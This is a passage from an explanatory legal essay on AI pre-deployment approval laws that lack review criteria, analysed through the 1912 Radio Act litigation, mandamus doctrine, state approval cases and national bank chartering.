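# Pre-Deployment Approval of AI Models by Regulators Without Statutory Review Criteria

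## What is an approval power without review criteria?

Pre-deployment approval requires a developer to get a public body's agreement before releasing an AI model. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and builders of nuclear reactors have worked under similar rules for decades. Proposals for AI mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, though each law defines them differently. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes an early framework from US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included a licensing regime for advanced models.

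A complete approval law forbids releasing a model without an official's consent and sets out the findings the official must make to give or refuse it. Those findings are the review criteria. If a legislature enacts the prohibition without the criteria, the official has the power to approve models but no legal rules for when to use it.

A legislature that wants control over AI releases may well prohibit unapproved releases before anyone has agreed on the test for approval. Drug regulators know roughly where to look for harm. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the example of liver damage, for which researchers have developed a set of measurements and statistics. They doubt that the harms of frontier AI are understood well enough for the same method to carry over easily. In January 2024, Smith wrote that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy".

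### How approval differs from notification, disclosure and enforcement

Carpenter and Ezell define "approval regulation" as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a step such as releasing a product, then uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. They argue that the testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can dictate how firms test because firms need particular results to win approval. Firms also test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator's standard for release is probably higher than their own. Pre-deployment approval is a broader category, since a law can give a regulator a veto without requiring firms to test. The incentive to test well also depends on firms having some idea of the regulator's standard, and without review criteria they may have to guess.

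Smith divides the making of a frontier system into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, and a government could require a licence at any of these stages. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also discuss approval for both training and release, whether the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or sells access over the internet. Pre-deployment approval covers only the release of a finished model to users.

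A notification requirement is much less demanding for a developer than an approval requirement. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets a threshold of computing power or high-impact capability, or once the provider knows that it will. The provider does not need the Commission's consent, and it can argue in the same notice that the model does not belong in the "systemic risk" class.

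Disclosure is directed at the public. California's SB 53, which Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building SB 53* lists as in force since 1 January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website before deploying a new frontier model. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the duty also covers substantially modified versions of existing models. The developer meets it by publishing the report and needs no official's agreement, so the duty is not an approval rule even though it applies before release.

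Enforcement after the fact lets developers release a model without prior approval and punishes harm that follows. For example, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Private lawsuits for damages also come after the harm. Smith traces much of the early support for licensing to the worry that some advanced models could cause harms too severe to deal with afterwards.

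A power to block a model is similar to a power to approve it, and people often confuse the two. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Senate draft that would create a blocking power. If the official does nothing, the model stays off the market under an approval rule but can be released under a blocking power. A deemed-approval clause, under which an application succeeds if the regulator misses its deadline, makes an approval rule more like a blocking power.

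### The legal terms

A statute is a law that a legislature enacts, and a regulation is a rule that an agency makes, usually under authority from a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that agencies can write more detailed rules and revise them faster, while a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. A regulation can clarify a statutory definition but generally cannot override it. An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. It cannot create a new mandatory licensing regime unless it enforces powers that an existing statute grants, as De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*.

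The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how US federal agencies make rules and decide individual cases, and how courts review their actions. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a "license" to include an agency permit, certificate, approval, registration "or other form of permission". A federal official who approves an AI model therefore grants a licence under the APA, whatever the statute calls the approval. "Licensing" includes denying a licence and attaching conditions to one, and "agency action" includes a denial and a failure to act.

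In *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"*, Rogers (1983) says an agency has discretion when, on clear facts, the law lets it make more than one choice. He gives the example of a licence with just three conditions: a ten-dollar fee, an age above eighteen and eyesight better than 20/40. Once nobody disputes that an applicant meets them, the agency has to issue the licence, so it has no discretion. People may still argue over whether an applicant is old enough, but Rogers does not count settling that as discretion, because it is a question of fact with one right answer.

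Rogers then distinguishes exceeding discretion from abusing it. An agency exceeds its discretion when it makes a choice outside the permitted range, as when it hires a seventeen-year-old although the law sets a minimum age of eighteen. It abuses its discretion when it makes a permitted choice for an improper reason, as when it hires an eligible twenty-year-old in return for a bribe. He reserves the phrase "committed to agency discretion" for cases where the law does not limit the agency's reasons at all. For example, if the Army may post a private anywhere for any reason, the posting is committed to the Army's discretion.

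An official has a ministerial duty when the law leaves only one choice. The classic definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State of Mississippi v. Johnson*, a case from its December 1866 term, which describes "a simple, definite duty, arising under conditions admitted or proved to exist". The Court illustrated this with two earlier cases. In *Marbury v. Madison*, the government had appointed a justice of the peace and had signed and sealed his commission, so the Secretary of State only had to deliver it. In *Kendall*, the Postmaster General refused to credit two contractors with money that another official, acting under an act of Congress, had already found due to them. In both cases, officials had finished exercising judgment before the dispute began. By contrast, the Court refused to treat the President's duties under the Reconstruction Acts, which included assigning generals to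 military districts, as ministerial.

Mandamus is a court order that makes an official carry out a ministerial duty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual entry *215. Mandamus*, it is available only when the duty is nondiscretionary and plainly defined and the plaintiff has no other adequate remedy. If the official has a choice to make, a court cannot use mandamus to dictate how to make it.

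Most challenges to federal agencies seek judicial review under the APA, in which a court examines whether a decision was lawful. *Judicial Review*, a summary by ACUS (the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure), lists the grounds on which a court must set a decision aside. These include arbitrariness, abuse of discretion, lack of statutory authority, breach of the Constitution and defective procedure. A developer that wins on one of these grounds usually gets a new decision from the agency, whereas one that wins mandamus can get the approval itself.

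The Congressional Research Service explains in *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) that courts start from a strong presumption in favour of judicial review, but that the APA allows challenges only to "final" agency action and excludes action "committed to agency discretion by law". In limited situations, a plaintiff can also go outside the APA and argue that an official acted ultra vires, meaning beyond their legal powers.

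### Four ways for criteria to be missing

Laws on frontier models often specify in detail which models they cover, but these details are not review criteria. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that the final version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. If an approval law borrowed that definition, a developer would know whether it had to apply, but the definition would not help it predict whether its model would be approved.

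The most extreme case is a bare approval clause, which requires approval but sets no test for granting it. The official can grant or refuse approval, and the only text either side can argue from is the word "approval" and whatever the rest of the statute suggests about its purpose.

A statute can instead list factors and set no threshold. The EU AI Act does something similar in Annex XIII, which lists seven criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The Act is less vague than a list alone, because it also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations. If a legislature used such a list for approvals, a developer would know what the regulator would look at and could complain if it ignored a factor. But the developer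 could not tell how good a result had to be, or how a bad score on one factor would weigh against a good score on another.

A statute can also require an agency to write the test later. How much this leaves open varies. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset only the computing thresholds in the definition, starting in 2027. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, gave the Commerce Department much more freedom to define the "set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting duties. Both supplied a figure to apply until the agency acted, so a delay would not have left a gap. Deferring criteria without an interim test is riskier, because if the approval requirement takes effect first, the statute works as a bare approval clause until the agency acts. Among current bills, the American AI Security Act would leave regulations to the Commerce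 Department, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* (2026).

Finally, officials can run an approval practice with no statute behind it. In this de facto licensing, firms wait for consent because they expect trouble if they do not. De Mooy describes the US government's mid-2026 reviews of frontier models in these terms, as an informal process without published criteria or defined timelines, even though the executive order in the Federal Register expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing. Under a bare approval clause, a court has a text to interpret and the developer has a formal refusal to challenge, but under an informal practice the developer may first have to show that the government decided anything at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have declined to review agency negotiating positions and press releases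 because they did not count as agency action.

### A sample clause and a refusal

An invented statute makes the problem easier to handle. Its operative sentence reads:

> "No person shall deploy a covered model without the approval of the Director."

Suppose Congress has enacted a statute that requires the Director of a federal agency to approve every "covered model" before it is deployed, and that defines the term clearly enough that everyone knows which models need approval. The statute doesn't tell the Director to make any findings, weigh any factors or write regulations. It has no deadline and no provision on appeals.

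A developer applies for approval of a covered model, and the model passes every test the government has. The Director still refuses approval because the developer has no liability insurance to compensate people the model harms, even though the statute does not mention insurance.

The usual argument does not arise here, because nobody disputes the test results. Nor is this an easy case of misconduct, such as a refusal out of malice or for want of a bribe, which would be improper under almost any statute. The only problem with the official's reason, insurance, is that Congress did not mention it. A conscientious official might still give that reason, since insurance has some connection with the harm a model could do and regulators in other fields ask for it.

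In Rogers's example, the agency must issue the licence once the applicant has shown three things. If the statute lists no such requirements, there are two ways to read whether the Director must approve. An applicant with nothing to prove may be entitled to approval, so that the Director's duty is ministerial and mandamus is available. Or the power to approve may include a power to refuse, and Congress, by listing no requirements, left the choice to the Director.

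The denial of a licence is agency action as the APA defines it, but a court might still be unable to review the refusal because the APA excludes matters committed to agency discretion. To find the refusal arbitrary, a court needs a standard to judge it against, and the sample clause provides very little guidance.

Whether the Director may require insurance is a separate question from whether the Director may refuse approval, because an official with the power to refuse can still use it for a reason the law does not allow. The APA includes the "conditioning" of a licence in its definition of licensing, but that definition describes what agencies do and does not give them the power to do it. Any authority to make insurance a condition of approval would have to come from the Director's own statute, which has only one sentence on this point.

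## What happened when radio licences had no grounds for refusal?

Congress once enacted a radio law close to the sample clause. In *An Act to regulate radio communication*, the U.S. Congress (1912) forbade anyone to send radio signals across state lines "except under and in accordance with a license" from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress did not specify what the Secretary had to find before granting a licence. Between 1912 and 1926 the Justice Department and the courts worked out what power this left him, and by 1926 nobody was in charge of the airwaves.

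### What the 1912 Act required

An applicant had to be a citizen of the United States or Puerto Rico, or a company incorporated there. The licence had to state the station's owner, location, purpose and hours, and the wavelengths "authorized for use by the station for the prevention of interference". Operating without a licence was a misdemeanor, punishable by a $500 fine and the loss of the equipment.

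Congress wrote the operating rules itself, in nineteen regulations. Private and commercial stations had to keep off the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which Congress reserved for the government. They also had to go silent for distress calls and use no more power than a message needed. An owner who broke a regulation owed $100, and could lose the licence for repeated violations.

The Act gave the Secretary no general ground for refusing a licence. Its main restriction was that new shore stations could not get a commercial licence within fifteen nautical miles of certain naval and military stations, including Arlington and Key West. Elsewhere, the Act let him waive the regulations "in his discretion" where no interference could result, which suggests that Congress gave him a choice explicitly when it wanted him to have one.

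Broadcasting did not exist when Congress passed the Act. Davis (1927) writes in *The Law of Radio Communication* that Congress was mainly thinking of ships and may have borrowed the idea of licensing stations from the laws on licensing vessels. Davis knew the Act well from serving as the Commerce Department's solicitor.

### *Hoover v. Intercity Radio*

The question of refusal came up before the Act took effect. According to Davis, a New York company applied to run a transatlantic telegraph station at Sayville, on Long Island, and the Secretary had reason to believe that German investors controlled it. American-owned companies were not allowed to operate in Germany, so he asked the Attorney General whether he could refuse the licence. His reason, much like the Director's demand for insurance in the sample case, was sensible but not one that Congress had mentioned. In an opinion of 24 October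 1912, the Attorney General told him that he had to issue the licence, because Congress had kept control of radio for itself and the Secretary had "no general regulative power".

Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, had a better reason to refuse. The Intercity Radio Company had been sending wireless telegrams between New York and other cities since January 1920, and when its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover would not issue another. He said he could not find a wavelength on which the company would not interfere with government and private stations. He also argued that he had full discretion to grant or refuse a licence. The company sought mandamus, a court order compelling him to issue the licence, arguing that his duty was ministerial and left him no discretion. It won. Hoover appealed, and the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia ruled against him in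 *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co* (1923).

Congress had written the Act's regulations largely to limit interference, so Hoover's reason for refusing the licence fit the Act's main purpose. The court still rejected it, reasoning that Congress knew in 1912 that stations would interfere with each other and had tried to minimize interference because nobody could eliminate it. On that reading, an applicant did not lose its right to a licence just because its station would interfere with others.

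The judges then looked at what legislators had said when they passed the bill. A House committee had reported that the licensing section gave the Secretary no "discretionary power over the issue of licenses". It described licensing as an enumeration of stations, like the system that documented more than 25,000 merchant vessels. The chairman of the Senate committee had said that issuing licences was compulsory. The court acknowledged that committee reports do not bind judges, but it followed these reports because they fitted the text of the law. It also agreed with the Attorney General's 1912 opinion.

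Since every licence had to state a wavelength, Hoover could still argue that he could not issue one if no wavelength was suitable. The court answered that issuing the licence did not depend on fixing the wavelength. He had to do both, and his only choice was which wavelength to name. He was supposed to pick the one he judged would cause the "least possible interference", even if none was suitable.

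These judges had a committee report that directly answered the disputed question. Without it, the same text would have been more open to argument, so the case can prove less about other licensing laws. The U.S. Supreme Court (1924) dismissed the government's appeal by agreement of the parties, without settling the point. Davis reports that Intercity's station had been abandoned and dismantled while the appeal was pending.

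The court had left Hoover the power to choose each station's wavelength, and he made full use of it. By 1923 several hundred broadcasting stations were trying to share two wavelengths. He called the industry to a conference in Washington that March, and on its advice began to assign wavelengths station by station. As long as stations cooperated, this achieved much of what a power to refuse licences would have achieved.

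Hoover knew he needed a better law. The Radio Service Bulletin (1922) records that an earlier conference had asked Congress to give the Secretary adequate authority, and Hoover, in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation*, called the state of radio telephony "simply intolerable". Congress was slow to respond. Kahn recounts in *Documents of American Broadcasting* that Hoover decided in November 1925 to stop authorizing new stations on the 89 frequencies then available for broadcasting. It is hard to see how the 1923 ruling allowed this.

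### *United States v. Zenith Radio*

The Zenith Radio Corporation ran a station at Mount Prospect, Illinois. Its licence of September 1925 let it broadcast on 332.4 metres only from 10 to 12 on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. The government alleged that Zenith broadcast outside its hours on 19 December 1925 and three other dates. It did so on 329.5 metres, which the Federal Radio Commission (1927), the agency Congress later set up to regulate radio, listed among six wavelengths assigned to Canada.

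The government prosecuted Zenith and one of its associates. Nobody disputed the facts, so in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), a federal district court in Illinois only had to decide whether breaking the terms of the licence was a crime under the first section of the Act.

Judge Wilkerson agreed with the *Intercity* court that the Secretary had to issue the licence. He added that Congress had withheld any power to make further regulations. The Act required a licence to state the station's hours, and the government took this as a power to set them. Wilkerson thought this requirement more likely referred to a rule Congress itself had written, which kept some stations near naval and military ones off the air for the first fifteen minutes of each hour.

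If the government were right, Wilkerson asked, "what is the test or standard established by Congress" for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric? He identified none and quoted the Supreme Court's warning in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* against "purely personal and arbitrary power". Courts try to read a statute in a way that avoids constitutional doubt, so instead of striking the Act down, he treated the missing standard as a reason to think that Congress had never given Hoover the power.

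The result also depended heavily on the case being a prosecution. Courts read criminal statutes strictly and convict only when the conduct falls plainly within the text, and the phrase about hours was ambiguous. Wilkerson also noted that Zenith's broadcasts fell under the fifteenth regulation, which limited certain private stations to wavelengths of 200 metres or less unless they had special permission. Congress had set a $100 penalty for breaching that regulation. He held that this specific penalty displaced the general offence, which carried a larger fine and forfeiture, and he found for the defendants.

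His stated conclusion was limited to the rules for criminal statutes. If Hoover had revoked the licence and Zenith had sued, a judge would have faced the same question about standards but would not have had to apply the strict criminal rule, and might have answered differently.

Both the *Intercity* and *Zenith* courts thought the Secretary had to issue licences. They differed over whether he could set terms, but even on that point the *Intercity* judges had discussed only wavelengths, while Wilkerson's question about standards in *Zenith* concerned broadcasting hours. Davis therefore overstated the conflict in calling *Zenith* "diametrically opposed" to *Intercity*.

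### The 1926 opinion and the months after it

Hoover wrote to the Attorney General in June 1926 to ask what powers he still had. William Donovan, the Acting Attorney General, replied on 8 July in an opinion that Kahn reprints. He confirmed that broadcasting without a licence was an offence, but said that Hoover had to issue a licence to any eligible applicant and could not limit how long it lasted. Hoover also had no general authority to fix a station's hours or power.

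Donovan had more difficulty with wavelengths, because the *Intercity* court had said that Hoover could choose them. He read the court's remarks as applying only to the "normal" wavelength that the first regulation required each station to designate. The second regulation also let stations use other wavelengths outside the government's band. A station could therefore accept the wavelength in its licence and broadcast on a different one.

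Wilkerson had assumed that the fifteenth regulation covered Zenith, so a station that strayed from its licence terms still faced a $100 penalty. Donovan went further, deciding that broadcasting was "bona fide commercial business", which put broadcasters outside that regulation. They still needed licences, but Hoover could not refuse to issue them, and broadcasters could ignore most of the terms he set.

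A federal court soon suggested a way around the problem. In *Carmichael v. Anderson*, a dispute between two Missouri stations on the same wavelength, Hoover had made the stations agree on a schedule before he granted a licence. The court thought the licence could include restrictions that the parties had accepted. Davis doubted this, and his objection seems right, because the Secretary's authority came from Congress and private companies could not enlarge it by agreeing to his terms.

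After the opinion, Hoover stopped assigning wavelengths, and his department wrote into each licence whatever wavelength the applicant had picked. Stations moved to better channels and raised their power. Kahn puts the number of new stations at about 200. When the Federal Radio Commission took over in March 1927, it found 732 stations on the air, or about eight for each of the 89 wavelengths. It also found 129 stations broadcasting between the authorized frequencies, where each disturbed its own wavelength and the regular ones on either side, and 41 American stations on or overlapping the Canadian channels.

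The crowding began before the legal rulings. Stations had been interfering with each other since at least 1923, and Hoover had closed the band to newcomers eight months before Donovan's opinion. The rulings took away the tools Hoover had been using to manage the crowding. Congress was already working on a replacement. The House had passed a radio bill in March 1926, a month before *Zenith*, and the Senate passed its own version six days before Donovan's opinion, but the two chambers could not agree on a text before the session ended.

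President Coolidge told Congress in December that radio had "drifted into such chaos" that its value was at risk. The next day he signed a stopgap resolution that limited new and renewed broadcasting licences to ninety days and required applicants to waive in writing any claim to own a wavelength.

### The standard Congress chose in 1927

Coolidge signed the Radio Act of 1927 on 23 February, more than seven months after Donovan's opinion. The Act created the five-member Federal Radio Commission and gave it the powers over wavelengths, hours and transmitting power that Hoover had lacked. The Commission was to grant a licence if the "public interest, convenience, or necessity would be served", as quoted in the Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts*. A refused applicant could appeal to the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia.

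This gave the regulator a clear power to refuse licences but only vague guidance on when to use it. Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners, called the job "a rather appalling responsibility" in an April 1927 speech that the Federal Radio Commission printed in its first report. He asked how anyone was to weigh grand opera against religious services, or jazz orchestras against lectures on the diseases of hogs.

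The technical problems were easier to deal with. The Commission moved the 41 stations off the Canadian channels and refused temporary permits for the in-between frequencies. New licences and a complete reallocation of frequencies took effect on 15 June, three months after the Commission first met.

Courts later made the standard more demanding. By the Federal Judicial Center's account, they were highly deferential for most of the 1930s, when one radio expert called the chance of a successful appeal "infinitesimal". In *Heitmeyer v. FCC* (1937), the appeals court overturned a refusal based on the applicant's finances, partly because the Federal Communications Commission, which had replaced the Radio Commission, had not stated a clear standard of financial responsibility. The next year, in *Saginaw Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*, the court held that the agency had to find the underlying facts, such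 as how much electrical interference a station would cause, before deciding whether it would serve the public interest. In *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court still left the agency wide room to regulate under the public interest standard.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

If a court treated the sample clause as these courts treated the 1912 Act, the Director would lose. Under *Intercity*, the developer could get mandamus compelling the Director to approve the model. Under *Zenith*, if the Director approved the model on condition that the developer bought insurance, the developer could not be convicted for ignoring the condition.

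But the judges in both cases relied on the nineteen regulations. They could say that Congress itself had regulated radio, and that a licence was useful even without discretion to refuse it, because it identified the station and recorded that the rules applied to it. The sample clause contains no such rules. If the Director has to approve every application, the requirement produces little more than a list of models, and a court may hesitate to conclude that Congress wanted only that. On the other hand, Wilkerson's question about standards would be harder for the Director to answer than it was for Hoover, who could at least point to the statute's many provisions on interference.

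Radio regulators also dealt with a harm, interference, that engineers could measure. After public hearings, the Federal Radio Commission decided that stations needed ten kilocycles of separation. The *Intercity* court could give Hoover a usable instruction to cause the least possible interference. If Carpenter and Ezell are right about how poorly researchers understand the harms of frontier models, nobody can yet write an equally precise instruction for AI regulators.

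Hoover refused licences because the airwaves were full. Bellows pointed out that the number of stations had a very low limit, while newspapers had no fixed limit. AI models resemble newspapers, since releasing one does not use up a channel that another needs. The Director would refuse a model because of the damage it might do, and a mistaken approval could have far more serious results than the whistles and garbled programmes that radio listeners put up with in 1926. A court would therefore be less likely to read an AI approval law as merely setting up a register, which is how the *Intercity* judges read the 1912 Act.

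The way Hoover's system failed is more relevant to AI. He regulated broadcasting for about three years by relying on one sentence in a court opinion and the industry's goodwill. This worked until a company licensed for only two hours of airtime a week decided it had little to lose by breaking its licence terms. An AI regulator whose statute requires approval but gives no criteria for it could probably also get most developers to accept its conditions, but it would depend on all of them continuing to comply.

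## Must an official approve when the statute gives no test?

Courts held that the Radio Act of 1912 required the Secretary of Commerce to issue licences. But courts have held that many other approval powers allow the official to refuse, including a power over bank charters that is worded more favourably to the applicant than the 1912 Act was. The wording of the approval clause matters, but judges have often relied just as much on the rest of the statute, its subject matter and its history.

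### The mandamus test

To get a court to order the approval itself, an applicant must show that the official's duty is ministerial. The test goes back to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) and *Kendall v. United States* (1838), where the officials had no discretion left to exercise. In *Marbury* the Supreme Court held that it lacked jurisdiction to order delivery of the commission, but in *Kendall* it upheld an order against the Postmaster General.

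Judge Wright (1962), in *Stewart Udall, Secretary of the Interior v. States of Wisconsin*, applied *Marbury* to a dispute over hunting licences. Congress had told the Secretary of the Interior to divide half of a wildlife fund among the states in proportion to their "paid hunting-license holders". The Secretary counted each hunter once, even if the hunter held several licences. Four states sought mandamus to make him count licences instead. The Secretary replied that the statute was vague enough to leave the choice to him.

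Wright disagreed. Congress had fixed the formula and required the Secretary to accept the states' own figures, so his role was "almost a purely mechanical one". The meaning of the formula was a question for the court. Although the states won on that point, they lost the case because the court agreed with the Secretary that "holders" meant people.

An ambiguous statute therefore does not automatically give an official a choice. A court can settle the meaning first and then ask whether the official has anything left to judge. But the two steps are hard to separate when the wording is very open. In *Panama Canal Co. v. Grace Line* (1958), the Supreme Court had warned against compelling officials whose duties depend on debatable inferences from "large or loose statutory terms". One of Wright's two colleagues thought that even the formula for counting hunters was too loose for a court to compel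 action, and a bare approval clause is much looser.

The wildlife statute also required the Secretary to approve each state's conservation project before any money was paid out. Wright wrote in a footnote that this approval might well involve a judgment that a court could not control by mandamus. No project was before the court, so the remark was not part of the holding, but it suggests that he saw approving a project as different in kind from applying a formula.

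A court can sometimes use mandamus to order a decision even when it cannot order an approval. In *National Anti-Vivisection Society v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Robson (1964) rejected the claim of a society that wanted the Commission to act against a Chicago television station for showing bullfights. He held that under the federal mandamus statute a court may order an official to act but may not direct how. The sample clause has no deadline, so mandamus could help a developer whose application the Director ignored, especially as the APA requires agencies to decide applications for required licences within a reasonable time. It would help much less if the Director had already decided against the developer.

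### "Approve", "shall" and "may"

State courts have considered what "approve" means since at least the nineteenth century. In *Cosner v. Board of Supervisors of Colusa County* (1881), a case before the California Supreme Court, the trustees of a swampland drainage district issued warrants to pay its debts, and each warrant needed the county supervisors' approval. The court presumed that when a legislature makes one person's act depend on an officer's approval, the officer may refuse, unless the context shows that the duty is merely clerical. The court saw real supervision in this case because the supervisors also received the trustees' plans and cost estimates and could inspect their accounts.

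Courts in other states reached similar results. In *Key v. Board of Education* (1915), the North Carolina Supreme Court let a school board refuse to approve a petition for an election on abolishing a school district. In *State, ex rel. Pilkinton, Prosecuting Attorney, v. Bush, Judge* (1947), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that the written approval a prosecutor needed from a judge to appoint deputies was more than a formality.

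An official may be free to refuse approval even when the statute says "shall." A Michigan statute said that a city housing commission's contracts "shall be approved" by the city's governing body. Flint's housing commission sent the city some contracts needed for a housing project that a company had proposed, and the city dropped the project without giving a reason. In *Alco Universal Inc. v. City of Flint*, Justice Williams rejected the company's argument that "shall be approved" required the city to approve whatever contracts it received. He wrote that a power to approve normally implies a power to disapprove, and the court refused mandamus.

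A Massachusetts court read "shall" the other way in a pension case. John Hoban, who worked at a county prison, had been its appointed master for six weeks when he applied to retire on a pension based on a master's pay. The statute said that a veteran with thirty years' service "shall", at his own request and "with the approval of the retiring authority", be retired. The Boston Retirement Board refused because it thought six weeks was too short. In *Hoban v. Boston Retirement Board* (1969), Justice Reardon held that the board's approval was ministerial and that Hoban was entitled to the pension.

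Reardon's main evidence was that in 1920 the legislature had several bills on veterans' pensions before it, some with "shall" and some with "may", and enacted "shall". A neighbouring section said that incapacitated veterans "may" be retired "in the discretion of said authority", so the legislature evidently knew how to give a board a choice.

The Massachusetts statute also had the board verify that the applicant was a veteran with thirty years' service. The board's approval would therefore have served a purpose even if the board had to approve everyone who met those conditions. Williams identified no comparable conditions in the Michigan statute, where an approval that the city could not withhold would have done very little. The sample clause is closer to the Michigan statute on this point.

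But in almost all the cases that found discretion, one public body was checking how another spent public money or filled a public office. No one starts with a right to a housing contract with the city of Flint, whereas a developer could freely release its own model before the statute required permission. Hoban, who won, was also claiming something for himself that the law had promised on stated terms. A court could reasonably hesitate to apply a presumption about warrants and appointments to a licence for private business.

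### The rest of the statute, its subject and its history

Williams relied more on the surrounding provisions than on the word "approve". The Michigan act excused the housing commission from seeking approval for minor transactions, such as leases with tenants. If approval had been automatic, the legislature would have had little apparent reason to distinguish large contracts from small ones. The city also issued the bonds that paid for housing projects, so automatic approval would have given the commission "a book of blank checks" on the city's credit. Williams used these features to distinguish California, Montana and New Jersey cases that a colleague had relied on, noting that housing authorities in those states issued their own bonds.

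Detailed rules can also help the applicant. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio*, the court treated the 1912 Act's nineteen regulations as a sign that Congress had kept the power to regulate for itself. Rules about how an applicant must behave leave the official less to decide. But a duty to submit plans and estimates to the official, as in the California swampland case, makes sense only if the official is supposed to consider them.

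The subject matter also influenced Williams, who assumed that legislators would want elected officials to protect the city's money. Few statutes have anything like the House report in *Intercity*, so a court usually has to give more weight to the law's purpose.

### National bank charters

A national bank needs a certificate from the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, before it can open. The rule is in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, in wording that derives from an 1864 act. The Comptroller examines the bank's capital, its directors and its compliance with the statute. If the bank appears "lawfully entitled" to start business, he "shall give" it a certificate. But he "may withhold" the certificate if he has reason to think that the shareholders formed the bank for purposes other than the legitimate ones in the act.

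Read alone, the two sections on certificates appear to impose a ministerial duty with one narrow exception. Neither makes a town's need for another bank a condition of approval, yet Comptrollers have refused charters for lack of need for much of the system's history.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *The Comptroller of the Currency in Historical Perspective* shows that early Comptrollers disagreed about whether they could refuse to charter a bank that met the legal requirements. Hugh McCulloch, who became the first Comptroller in 1863, asked about the local economy, the organizers' reputations and the existing banks before sending out application forms. On one letter he wrote, "Send law but express opinion bank not needed". But in 1881, Comptroller John J. Knox told Congress that he had "no discretionary power in the matter" and had to approve any group that met the requirements.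 His successors mostly followed that view until the financial panic of 1907.

In 1909 the Office began requiring three local public officials to state that they believed conditions would let a well-managed new bank succeed. In 1926 it approved 44 percent of applications, down from nearly 73 percent over the previous eight years. About 14,000 banks suspended business between 1921 and 1933. According to the Office, the law from 1935 listed factors for federal bank supervisors to consider, including a new bank's capital, earnings prospects and management, and the needs of its community. The word "shall" remained in the old charter section. The Office wrote this history in the 1960s to show that it had traditionally had wide latitude, which makes its candour about Knox more useful.

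In *Sterling National Bank of Davie v. William B. Camp* (1970), Judge Goldberg wrote that the charter section had "always" been recognized as giving the Comptroller "vast discretion" to approve or disapprove. Knox's statement shows that "always" was wrong. The court also did not have to decide whether the Comptroller could refuse a bank that met every requirement, because the case involved a Florida bank trying to stop him from chartering a competitor.

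In another case that year, the organizers of a proposed bank in Hartsville, South Carolina, argued that they had done everything the statute required and that the Comptroller therefore had no authority to refuse them. In *Pitts v. Camp*, Judge Simons (1970) first ruled only that a court could review the refusal. *Licensing Decisions of Federal Banking Agencies* (1975) reports that the district court was troubled that the statute appeared to give the Comptroller no broad discretion, but deferred to the Comptroller's "long and continued practice" of considering need and to the weight of earlier cases, including *Sterling*. The dispute later reached the Supreme Court as *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), which concerned how courts should review such a refusal.

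The reasoning is a little circular. *Sterling* relied on what courts had supposedly always accepted, and the *Pitts* court then relied on *Sterling*. Still, the broad reading prevailed. In *Licensing Decisions of the Federal Banking Agencies*, ACUS described the banking agencies' statutory discretion as "exceptionally broad".

### Why banks and radio came out differently

The wording of the two acts cannot explain the results, since "shall give" favored bank organizers more than anything in the 1912 Act favored radio stations. The bank statute did let the Comptroller consider "any other facts" that came to his knowledge. That gave judges some text to rely on, though the court in *Sterling* used the phrase mainly to show that he could gather information without a formal hearing.

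Past practice probably mattered most. By the time the *Pitts* court ruled, Comptrollers had been weighing local need for decades, though they had not always done so. By contrast, before the 1912 Act took effect, the Attorney General had said the Commerce Department had no power to refuse eligible radio applicants.

The judges also knew what happened when banks failed. Ordering the Comptroller in 1970 to charter every qualified applicant would have meant returning to the policy of the 1880s, despite a later wave of failures that many people blamed partly on having too many banks. The *Intercity* court had no such disaster to consider. By 1970, a court could also call a power discretionary and still review its use for arbitrariness under the APA, which did not exist in Hoover's time.

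A new AI statute would have no history of administrative practice, so the first Director's conduct could influence how courts later read it. If the Director spent several years approving every model that passed the government's tests, developers would cite that as evidence of a ministerial duty to approve. The bank cases suggest that this evidence would not be decisive, because the courts accepted the stricter policy even though earlier Comptrollers had said they had no power to adopt it.

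### California's permit-by-permit approach

California courts have developed the distinction furthest in environmental law. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) generally requires an agency to study a project's environmental effects before giving a discretionary approval, but exempts ministerial approvals. Neighbours who want a study therefore argue that the official had discretion, while the city and the builder argue that there was none, which reverses the usual positions.

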